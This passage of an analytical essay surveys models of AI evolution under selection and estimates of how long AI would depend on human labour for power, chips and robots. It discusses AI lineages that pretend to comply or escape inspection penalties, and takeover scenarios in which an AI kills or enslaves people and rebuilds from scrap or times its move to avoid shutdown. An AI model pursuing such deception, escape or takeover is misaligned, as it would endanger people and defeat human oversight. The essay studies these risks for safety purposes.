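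*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves in an open environment and those that spread best become common. Small programs have already evolved without a breeder inside sealed computers. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, programs competed for memory and processing time, and parasites soon appeared that used other programs' code to copy themselves. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could evolve much faster than living things because it could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself without waiting for lucky mutations. According to TechRadar's summary, *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people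 need to survive.

In a 2025 paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. Companies, customers and regulators want obedient and helpful systems, so those are the ones that get copied, much as farmers bred docile cattle. Boudry and Friederich argued that selfishness would evolve only if AI systems reproduced without human supervision, as feral animals do.

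Müller and his co-authors objected that farmers select animals for traits such as milk and wool, which do not affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, and humans have always kept control by being more intelligent. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that programmers have bred ever stronger chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it has had no opportunity to escape control, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of how agents that can spend money and run code would behave.

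They also pointed out that control over copying is already scattered. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some users will select for systems that evade filters or attack computers. Boudry accepted that this could do harm but still called it breeding, because somebody would want the harmful traits. Dogs also came from thousands of independent breeders. This is a fair point about where the behaviour comes from, but people have also bred dogs to fight. Domestication suits an animal to its breeder's purposes, which may not make it safe for anyone else.

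The two sides disagree less about the feral case. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or by malice, and that attempts to wipe it out would select for strains that resist removal, as antibiotics have done with bacteria. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Neither side offers a way to measure how close a given system is to going feral. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) asked for such a measure so that regulators would know when to step in.

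### A model of failure and repair

The financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao model the dispute mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They start from Butler's conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because they need them, and ask whether selection would produce that kindness.

The population model tracks AI instances, each defined as enough computing power to run one copy of a standard AI model. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, an instance takes one of two actions. The self-directed action puts all of the instance's resources into making more copies. The aligned action gives up some of that copying to provide a service to people, such as maintaining a power grid. "Aligned" here describes what the instance does, whatever its goals. Copies inherit their lineage's aligned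 share, which is the fraction of its instances that take the aligned action.

Most cycles are normal, but sometimes a shock, such as a corrupted update, a shared hardware failure or a power cut, hits every instance in a lineage at once. Instances then survive only if they are restored. People restore some, preferring those that have been helpful, and a lineage may also be able to restore its own instances.

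The letters below have different meanings from those in the bargaining model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | the chance of a shock in each cycle |
| c | the fraction of normal copying that an aligned instance gives up |
| s | targeting accuracy: the chance that people restore an aligned instance after a shock (for a self-directed one it is 1 − s) |
| h_H | the number of instances that one human restoration brings back |
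| h_A | the number of instances that each instance leaves after a shock without human help |
| f | the aligned share |

If s is one half, people help both sorts of instance equally. Selection then always drives the aligned share to zero, however much the AI systems depend on people and however much good the aligned ones do. Suppose an aligned lineage makes up half of all instances, and its services make people prosperous enough to build 20 per cent more data centres in each cycle. If both lineages can use the new centres equally, both grow, but only the aligned one gives up a tenth of its copying each cycle. After seven cycles, its share has fallen from half to about a third.

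A healthy society benefits every AI that depends on it, including those that harm it. Selection can therefore favour a helpful lineage only if that lineage gets some benefit its rivals do not. This is a serious problem for any version of the virus-and-host argument that relies on selection to produce restraint.

### Alignment as insurance

Restoration can supply that advantage when people direct it at instances that have helped them. An aligned lineage then copies more slowly in every normal cycle but benefits from restoration after a shock.

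In this example, the shock probability p is 0.02, the alignment cost c is 0.10, people identify aligned instances perfectly (s = 1), and AI cannot restore itself (h_A = 0). A hundred cycles contain two shocks on average, so the table compares lineages that start at the same size and go through 98 normal cycles and two shocks.

| Aligned share | Copying given up in each normal cycle | Share restored after each shock | Final size, relative to the largest |
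|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.6% |

The fully self-directed lineage dies in the first shock. The fully aligned one survives every shock but falls far behind in between. Because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, the winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which here is

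p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf)

plus a constant. Setting the slope of this to zero gives f = p/c, or 20 per cent. So even with perfect targeting and complete dependence, selection favours a lineage in which four instances out of five do nothing for people.

The general formula, when people give help only after shocks, is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with negative values counting as zero and values above one as one. The first subtraction is for human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The other is for the AI's own repairs, which make human help less valuable.

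| Targeting accuracy | AI's restoration capacity, relative to the human one | Selected aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 86% | 0 | 1% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |

Alignment disappears when targeting accuracy falls to about 86 per cent, or when the AI's restoration capacity reaches about a fifth of the human capacity. Selection would therefore stop favouring AI that helps people while it still relied on them for most of its repairs.

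Rewards in normal times are more effective. If people also give favoured instances extra resources, worth a fraction B of their normal copying, selection favours full alignment once (2s − 1)B is at least c. With an accuracy s of 90 per cent and the same alignment cost c, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough, even if shocks almost never happen. The reward must be something AI needs and people control, such as chips or electricity, so this also works only while people keep that control.

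Selection spreads helpful behaviour in this model, but people create its advantage by choosing which AI systems to help. This is closer to imposed restraint than to a virus sparing its host. It resembles Kennedy's account of the common cold, in which people keep the virus mild by avoiding the sick.

Targeting may be harder than it looks. Lo and Zhao let people restore helpful instances one at a time, but a shock hits something the whole lineage shares. If a single patch repairs the weights for every copy, it restores both aligned and self-directed instances, and targeting accuracy falls towards one half. People could still refuse to repair a lineage with a bad record, but they would then lose its helpful members too.

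### An AI that cannot repair itself

The selected amount of alignment may be too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao describe human growth in each generation with an equation that can be written as

g + E[fb − (1 − f)d]

where g is how fast the human population would grow without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity, and d is the harm from self-directed activity. E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. When exposure is very large, g hardly matters, and people need an aligned share above d/(b + d) for their numbers to grow. If self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good, the required share is a half. The 20 per cent in the worked example would be enough only if aligned activity did more than four times as much good as self-directed activity did harm.

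If the aligned share is too low, the outcome depends on whether AI can restore itself. If it can't, the model gives the result closest to the virus argument. As the human population shrinks, so does its capacity to restore AI. Each shock then destroys more of the AI population, exposure falls and people recover. In one simulation, where the selected share was 20 per cent and the required share was 32 per cent, humans declined, the AI population collapsed after them, and both later grew back. Lo and Zhao prove that an AI population that cannot restore itself cannot drive the number of humans to zero, provided that its effect on human growth has an upper limit and that humans' capacity to restore AI falls to zero as their population does.

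If human help stopped completely, the next shock would destroy the AI. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock per cycle and 50 cycles in a human generation, the chance that the AI would be destroyed within one generation is at least 64 per cent.

The AIs in the model don't foresee any of this. Their population harms people until it has undermined its own support, and people survive because it collapses. A lethal parasite similarly dies out once its surviving hosts are too scattered to infect.

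The proof rules out a permanent decline to zero, but the human population could still become extremely small before it recovered. The simulations track the logarithm of population size, so a simulated population can never reach zero, whereas a real one that fell to a few hundred people could die out by chance. The harm in the model also stops as soon as the AI is gone, but an AI that had released an engineered disease or ruined the farmland would leave damage that kept killing people after its own collapse.

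AI instances in this model need people only after shocks, and in normal cycles they copy themselves without human help. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock in each cycle, shocks come 50 cycles apart on average, or 12 to 50 years. Real AI systems need people all the time to run power stations and make chips, so losing those people would harm them sooner. In this respect the model probably understates how much today's dependence protects people.

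### An AI that can

With enough capacity for self-repair, the AI population can keep growing while humans decline. If the AI population can outgrow people without their help and its aligned share stays below what people need, the human population in the model falls to zero. As the human population falls, AI systems depend less on humans to restore them, so selection favours even less alignment.

The same feedback can also raise the aligned share, because a growing human population can restore more AI systems, which makes human help more valuable. The outcome then depends on whether humans' capacity to restore AI systems grows faster than people's exposure to AI.

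Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times with the same settings and starting populations, changing only the timing of the shocks. Humans prevailed in 52 per cent of the runs, meaning that the aligned share rose above the level they needed within ten human generations. After that point in the model, their numbers always keep growing. In one successful run, five shocks hit the AI in the first human generation, which slowed its growth and gave people time to build their capacity. In one unsuccessful run, only one shock came early, and AI became abundant before it had much reason to be helpful.

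The 52 per cent figure comes from one set of invented numbers, so it isn't an estimate of humanity's chances. The effect of early failures also depends on assuming that human restoration capacity rises in proportion to population. In reality, that capacity probably depends more on the number of trained engineers and spare parts.

### How dependence wears away

So far the AI's capacity for self-repair has been fixed, but selection can also favour lineages that devote resources to it. In the worked example, a lineage that gives up 1 per cent of its copying can make a tenth of its instances aligned, and people will restore that tenth after a shock. If putting the same 1 per cent into its own repair robots would restore more than a tenth, selection favours the robots. At that threshold, the favoured strategy switches abruptly from getting all protection by helping people to not helping them at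 all.

Population growth can have the same effect without better technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances after each shock, however large the AI population is. At first, an AI lineage can restore 5 per cent as many of its instances as people could, and selection favours an aligned share of 15 per cent. When the AI population doubles, each instance can expect half as much human help, and the aligned share drops to 10 per cent. The share reaches zero when the population is slightly more than four times its original size.

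The loss of alignment is permanent only if AI can keep growing without human help. If people could at first restore every aligned instance, an AI that restores 5 per cent of its instances by itself would have to grow by a little over 6 per cent in each normal cycle. If it grows more slowly, shocks keep cutting the population back, and alignment can return. Dilution also requires human help to be scarce. Replacement chips are scarce, but one software patch can serve a million copies as easily as a thousand. Lo and Zhao drop the scarcity assumption in their simulations of the race.

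People might also stop targeting their help. Checking which AI systems behave well takes effort, and people who never check still benefit when the systems improve. Lo and Zhao model this with two types of human, one that targets its help and one that helps indiscriminately, each passing its habit on to its children. With the numbers used above, at least 71 per cent of people must target perfectly before selection favours any alignment. If those who check get no private benefit from it, their type dies out and so does alignment. If they keep some of the benefit, targeting can survive, but only if enough people already do it.

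This is the least convincing part of the model. Few people inherit their policy on AI from their parents. Societies can also pay collectively for things that benefit everyone, and a tax-funded inspector could do the checking for millions of people who never think about it. The free-rider problem would then become a political one, which a country can solve much faster than natural selection could undo the solution. Countries might also leave the checking to one another, which taxes within each country would not fix.

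### Penalties and their removal

People can withhold repairs, and at present they also decide which systems to run. Lo and Zhao therefore add a penalty that reduces the copying of any instance that people judge to be self-directed. An AI lineage can respond by complying, pretending to comply, or copying itself somewhere people do not control.

In the example, complying reduces an instance's copying by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. The table gives the number of copies each type leaves, where 1 is the number a self-directed instance would leave without any penalty.

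| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | pretending |

Real compliance spreads only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, the penalty is smaller than what an instance loses by complying. Above it, pretending to comply becomes safer than complying, because inspectors sometimes condemn compliant instances by mistake, and those instances then receive the heavy penalty too.

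The upper limit depends on how often inspectors make mistakes and how hard they are to fool. If they misjudged only one instance in fifty, compliance would win at every penalty above roughly 10 per cent. But if pretending were easier than complying, no penalty would produce real compliance. The example assumes that complying is easier, and nobody knows whether that would hold for a very capable AI.

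People could also lose the ability to impose penalties. In Lo and Zhao's model, people either rely on AI or keep up the skills they would need if it failed. The share who keep up their skills settles at the chance of an AI failure in each human generation, divided by the cost of the skills. If the chance is 10 per cent and the cost is 30 per cent, a third of people stay independent. Suppose that a fully independent society could impose a penalty of 50 per cent. A society where a third of people are independent could then impose about 17 per cent, which is enough, with perfect inspection, to outweigh a 10 per cent cost of compliance. If more reliable AI cut the chance of failure to 3 per cent, only a tenth of people would stay independent, and the penalty would shrink to 5 per cent. Better AI would have weakened human control without anyone deciding to give it up, an outcome close to the one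 Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Alignment imposed by people can fade once the penalties end. If people then help all instances equally and alignment reduces reproduction by 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within 50 cycles. The decline is much slower if people keep directing their help at aligned instances. In three such simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 87 per cent during the first human generation after control ended, although it was falling towards long-run values between 20 and 48 per cent. The typical time to approach those values ranged from 12 to 45 human generations.

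Feral dogs show a similar lag. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that they still wag their tails and have the short jaws that people bred into their ancestors. A delay of centuries would give people plenty of time to reintroduce controls if they were still able to. It would also make early good behaviour a poor guide to what selection would eventually produce.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

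Lo and Zhao did not fit the model to data. They say that its quantities are hard to estimate and that its thresholds are not forecasts. The chance of a shock is especially uncertain because nobody has a record of failures in which every copy of an AI lineage was wiped out and people did not restore it.

To see how much the choices matter, they drew 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI could not restore itself and that people gave no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 8 per cent of the combinations, and enough to meet the required share in 2.4 per cent. A reward of 20 per cent in normal times raised the second figure to 36 per cent. When they instead made shocks more frequent, targeting better, alignment less burdensome and the required share lower, all together, it rose to 99.7 per cent. These percentages mostly reflect the ranges chosen for the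 values. The large effect of rewards is more informative because it comes from adding a new incentive.

The 20 per cent result assumes that instances of a lineage choose their actions independently, so that some are always aligned when a shock arrives. But copies of one model tend to behave alike. If every instance in a lineage takes the same action in a given cycle, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With a shock probability of 0.02 and an alignment cost of 0.10, full alignment then requires people to target their help with about 99.4 per cent accuracy. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once the AI's own restoration capacity exceeds 0.6 per cent of the human capacity, compared with about 20 per cent when instances choose independently.

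### Coexistence without rival lineages

Chakraborty (2026) presents a more hopeful model, without competition, in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. It treats humans and AI as two populations that supply each other's needs, while governance limits conflict between them. The simulations track the state of human society, the development of AI, the strength of governance and the level of conflict.

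With moderate governance, humans and AI both did well, and the model's index of coexistence reached 0.99. Without governance, AI came to dominate and the index was 0.32. Very strict governance prevented domination but held back useful AI so much that the index was only 0.35. The outcome also depended on the starting point. Over a grid of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side benefited much. Most of the bad outcomes began with highly developed AI. The 52.5 per cent is a share of grid points, so its closeness to Lo and Zhao's 52 per cent is a coincidence.

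Chakraborty also proves that, under certain conditions, the system always settles into a single stable state, and that more governance makes those conditions easier to meet. That state may not be good, as the simulation with very strict governance shows. The general form of the model also assumes that society moves in whatever direction most quickly raises a certain score, which real societies have no built-in tendency to do. The score rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and room for AI to develop, and falls with conflict.

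The two models give different results mainly because Chakraborty's has no rival AI lineages. It therefore can't include the variant that causes most of the trouble in Lo and Zhao's model, which benefits from a healthy society but contributes nothing to it. Chakraborty's equations could describe a world with one AI system, or one in which regulators keep such variants out. Neither he nor Lo and Zhao estimated their model's settings from data, and he describes his simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency.

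### One evolutionary unit

Competition between lineages would matter less if each AI's success were tied to that of particular people. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that people and AI could begin to evolve as a single unit, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with the cells they lived in. For this to happen, children would have to inherit the interactions between humans and AI that affect survival and reproduction. He thought this could be as simple as copying the algorithms on a parent's device to the child's device. In 2025 he and the biologist Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI might together become a new kind of evolutionary individual.

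An AI inherited this way would have the same reason to be mild that a parasite has when it passes only from parent to offspring. Selection could also act on many separate families instead of one global society.

AI does not currently spread through families in this way. One company's model may serve hundreds of millions of unrelated people, who can switch to another at any time, and developers choose which version to copy next without considering how well its users' children fared. Human generations also turn over far too slowly to keep up with systems that change several times a year. Culture or law would have to tie each AI to a family and prevent companies from updating every family's AI at once.

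Even a successful merger with AI might not leave people in charge. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes, some of which moved to the host's nucleus, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

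## How much AI systems still need people, and for how long

The models above represent an AI's need for people as a number, such as Mohseni's θ or Lo and Zhao's restoration capacity. Nobody has measured either one, but we can see that people still work at every stage of keeping today's AI systems running, from mines to data centres.

### If everyone died at once

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, answered that both sides can lose a conflict, because an AI that killed everyone would lose its electricity and its supply of chips. Power stations need staff and spare parts. By his estimate, the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI systems last five to seven years, and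 only a few firms can carry out each step of making new ones. Much of what their engineers know was learned on the job and isn't written down, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

Heninger considers four ways the AI might get around its dependence on people. It could work out how to do all the jobs itself, but until it had practised, its survival would depend on untested skills. Even robots with perfect hands would not remove this risk, since most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade. The AI could practise before killing anyone, but people would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could enslave or persuade the workers it needs until it had learned their skills. Heninger thinks this is possible but hard, because those workers live all over the world. Or the AI might not care whether it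 survives. Heninger replies that such an AI probably has no long-term goals, and so has less reason to seize power and kill everyone.

These answers suggest that exterminating people suddenly would be reckless for an AI with long-term plans. They are less reassuring about a patient AI, which could keep the workers alive for twenty years while it learned their jobs.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, complained that Heninger had not put himself in the AI's place and tried to solve its problems. He agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for at least some time, but thought Heninger had overlooked obvious ways to shorten that time. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the essay is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, suggested that the AI might find a simpler way to make chips, or build enough automated industry to give itself years to learn the repairs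 it could not yet do. One reader expected the easiest route to independence to involve keeping some humans, possibly for generations.

Another reader worried about an AI too foolish to follow Heninger's reasoning. It could seize enough computers, communications and power to wreck society, then need maintenance when nobody is left to provide it. This would require much less capability than a successful takeover, so it could happen sooner.

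### How long the machinery would run

If people stopped working, electricity would probably fail first. Software already does much of the balancing of supply and demand, and many small hydroelectric, wind and solar sites have no staff. But people still run the control rooms, deliver fuel and repair broken lines. Research on how grids withstand disasters has concentrated on storms and cyberattacks, with very little on the loss of staff as of *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020).

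According to The Straight Dope's newspaper column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, most hydroelectric plants in good condition would, by rough estimate, run unattended for days or weeks, and gas plants would have fuel for as long as their pipelines held pressure. According to a longer extract from the column on the blog Isegoria, the average coal plant has enough coal for 45 to 60 days, and nuclear plants can go a year or more before they need refuelling.

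The coal and nuclear figures assume that some staff stay at work. A grid could also fail long before the fuel ran out, because supply and demand must constantly match and losing a few large plants can black out the rest of the grid. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel to run them for a day or two.

Chips also need cooling, and without it they shut themselves down within minutes. Software already adjusts the fans, pumps and chillers, and since 2018 Google has let an AI system control the cooling directly in some of its data centres. People still replace worn pumps and clean filters. An unattended cooling system might last for weeks or months, but a bad leak could stop it sooner.

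When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Software now handles many such failures without human help. In a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), the system spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training. People still often had to investigate errors that silently corrupted the calculations.

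On the supercomputer Delta, the longest-lasting 5 per cent of GPU errors accounted for 91 per cent of the computing time lost to errors, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025).

Software can work around a broken machine, but it can't replace a broken part. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and *ReviveMoE* (2026) adds that many of these failures needed the vendor to repair them. If every failure needed a repair and nobody made any, 48 per cent of the machines would still work after three years at the lower rate, and 16 per cent at the higher rate.

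The real decline would probably be slower, because restarting a machine clears many faults. Training also makes AI look more fragile than it is, because thousands of chips have to work in step and a single failure can stop them all. An AI that only wanted to keep running could use each surviving server separately.

### How long chips last

Heninger's figure of five to seven years is contested. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate of one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that estimate to a social-media post quoting what looks like a paid, anonymous interview.

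Companies report much longer lives for their chips. Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, according to analysts cited by Fortune (2025). Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* estimates that Microsoft's cloud service retired some of its GPUs seven to nine years after their launch. But companies that own or sell chips benefit when investors think the chips last. A service can also stay open for years while its owner replaces broken chips without saying so.

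The best public evidence on how long GPUs last comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) covers 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 (22 per cent) had at least one serious failure. Heat made a large difference. Goedecke found that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the coolest third of each cabinet survived for three years. After six years, over 90 per cent of the GPUs in the best positions still worked, compared with over 60 per cent of those in the worst.

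Titan's chips were much simpler than today's, and newer ones may not last as long. Nvidia's H100 has memory errors about three times as often as the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), although a memory error does not usually mean the chip has permanently failed.

Owners also discard chips that still work. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) includes an estimate that AI chips may work for five to ten years but be worth running for only three to five. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip becomes almost worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than people will pay for its output.

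An AI cut off from the chip factories could not buy newer chips, so it would keep every old chip it could power. Five to seven years is a fair estimate of how long a busy chip stays in service, but an AI that looked after its chips could run for longer than that. If wear depended only on use, an AI that ran a tenth of its chips at a time could make a seven-year supply last seventy years.

### New chips, mines and robots

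Making new chips is much harder than preserving old ones. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. In TSMC's factories, software routes the overhead vehicles that carry silicon wafers between machines, but engineers adjust and repair the machines. Without these engineers, production would stop almost at once, leaving the AI with whatever chips already existed.

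Some mines use driverless trucks and trains, but people maintain them and deal with whatever the machines cannot handle. A halt in mining would matter less at first, because an AI that was not trying to grow would need little new metal and could take copper and steel from abandoned buildings.

Robots could in principle do all this work. Factories already use more than four million industrial robots, but most of them repeat a few movements in a fixed place while people supply parts and do repairs. Robots also need chips. According to Techno-Science, this creates a circular dependency, because the robots that maintain the chip factories would need replacement parts from those factories. Humans have a similar circular dependency, since farmers need food to do the work of growing it, and this causes no trouble unless something breaks the whole circle at once.

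### A milestone for independence

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures AI capabilities, proposed forecasting when AI would become self-sufficient. She defines this as AI systems being able to keep copying themselves indefinitely, using their own chips, factories, power supply and robots.

To survive without people, AI systems would have to keep their power on, replace worn-out equipment and eventually build more of it, starting from quartz in the ground. They would also need new technology when materials ran short, and protection against rare disasters such as solar storms. Even an AI capable of all this could lose power if everyone died while people still ran the power stations, because it might not be able to build robots and get them there in time.

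Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because automated production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or habit would hold them back by more than a couple of years. AI companies could also take over the work of suppliers that automated too slowly.

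In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the stages an industry passes through as machines take over. No major industry has reached even the first stage, which she calls adequacy. For example, every tractor would sit idle if nobody could do farm work. The right-hand column of the table applies her stages to the chain that produces and runs AI.

| Stage | What happens to output if people leave | What an AI would lose by killing everyone |
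|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | it stops | everything, once stocks ran out |
| Adequacy | it falls steeply but does not stop | most of its output, perhaps for years |
| Parity | it falls, but less than if the AI left | a smaller but still substantial share |
| Supremacy | it rises | nothing |

The protection people get from being needed would therefore shrink in steps. At adequacy, AI systems could survive killing everyone but would still lose a great deal by doing it. At supremacy, people would use more resources than they contribute.

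Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy at AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than current AI needs, and that the remaining task would mostly be building enough robots. Her forecast depends heavily on this step from research to physical work.

### Ten years or fifty

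The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this step will take much longer. His median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with a less than 10 per cent chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does. He and Cotra debated their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (June 2026).

Lee has reported on robots that seemed ready long before they became common. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunch around a university campus and expected to see them everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still rare in most places. Ten years ago, the software in Waymo's self-driving cars could handle about 99 per cent of situations, but the company is still years from replacing most taxis.

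Lee thinks humanoid robots have worse problems. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Robots also run out of battery within hours and break down often, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Even after someone builds a robot that matches a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

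Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Companies already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some such method, but thinks developing it could take decades.

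The number of robots alone might not be an obstacle for long. Suppose manufacturers build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have built 10 million after ten years and 100 million a little over three years later. Even if each robot lasted only a year, 10 million would be in working order in the eleventh year, and if each lasted only a week, in about the seventeenth. But as Lee argues, a robot that has to go back to the factory every week makes no economic sense, so manufacturers would never double their output that many times.

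They also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know some quirk of a particular machine. Cotra answered that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a very capable AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

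Whether companies would replace a chip factory's staff depends on what they would gain. Lee doubted that it would make the factory run much faster, and if it didn't, the company would save little more than the staff's wages. Cotra thought companies would profit more from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply, and efforts to make chips in America have run short of trained workers. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he was less sure that automation would make them easier to build and run.

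The incentive to automate is also weaker further up the supply chain. A company might spend billions to automate a chip factory but nothing to automate the workshop that makes the factory's valves. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, because one design could learn many jobs.

Both said what they would watch for over the next few years.

| | Signs that self-sufficiency is near | Signs that it is far away |
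|---|---|---|
| Cotra | better robot hands, rising robot production, and machines taking over more tasks in chip factories and power supply | no progress in general-purpose robots, or little new automation in the AI supply chain |
| Lee | fast growth in cheap, reliable humanoid robots, even if their hands are poor | better robots in general but few humanoid ones, with people still loading and repairing specialised machines |

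So far the evidence is mixed. In 2025 Google DeepMind showed general-purpose robots that could cope with small changes in their surroundings, which fits Cotra's forecast. But Cotra says today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and for most tasks a simpler machine with a human helper is still cheaper, as Lee would predict. Neither of them knew how much of TSMC's physical work is already automated, and Cotra wants someone to find out.

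### Starting again from scrap

Cotra and Lee mostly discuss a slow path in which AI gradually learns to run a full industrial economy. That economy could be narrower than today's, since it would not need to make food or clothes. *AI industrial takeoff* uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself if it focused on the most important sectors.

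Byrnes describes a scenario in which an AI starts with much less. In his example, everyone suddenly dies and leaves behind an AI as able as a brilliant scientist. It runs on one chip, with a solar panel for power and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres and build more robots out of scrap. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, and the AI could keep its chips cool and free of dust, so its copies would have decades to learn how to make new chips.

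AI systems could make chips without rebuilding today's chip industry. ASML's machines print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which is fast but extraordinarily difficult. Byrnes suggests drawing the patterns with beams of electrons instead. The machines for this are far easier to build and can draw even finer patterns, but they work so slowly that no company could make cheap chips this way. An AI with plenty of land and no competitors could compensate by filling warehouses with millions of these machines.

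One critic predicted that the AI would lose electricity within weeks, as the grid and its generators failed. When Byrnes pointed out that solar panels could run the chips directly, the critic agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

The plan requires a very capable AI that can run on very little hardware, whereas the most capable systems today need servers full of GPUs. It also requires robots that can replace themselves before they wear out. Suppose a robot lasts six months and takes three months of one robot's work to build. Each robot can then build two successors, so the population grows. If building one takes eight months instead, each robot leaves an average of 0.75 successors, and the population dies out, like a parasite whose R0 is below one.

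Students have built remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum a floor and cook a meal, even without fingers. This supports Cotra's view that how well a robot is controlled matters more than its body, though cooking a meal is far easier than building another robot.

On the slow path, dependence would protect people from extermination until machines had taken over the work of millions of them. That would take about a decade if Cotra is right and several decades if Lee is. On the lean path, most of the hardware already exists, so the protection could end as soon as AI software was good enough, and people could not foresee this by counting factory robots.

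An AI that took the lean path would still give up most of the world's computing power and might need decades to recover it, so an AI that felt safe would do better to wait. The lean path would appeal more to an AI that expected people to shut it down soon, because it raises the chance of surviving an early strike (q in the timing calculation).

### Needing some people without needing society

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Official lists of essential workers are longer, but they cover what a population needs in an emergency. The Economic Policy Institute's *Essential workers by industry, 2019* gives a US total of 55 million, and Brookings' *How to protect essential workers during COVID-19* gives a range of 49 to 62 million. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme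 pandemics* that at most 45 million workers are vital to the basic functioning of society and cannot work from home.

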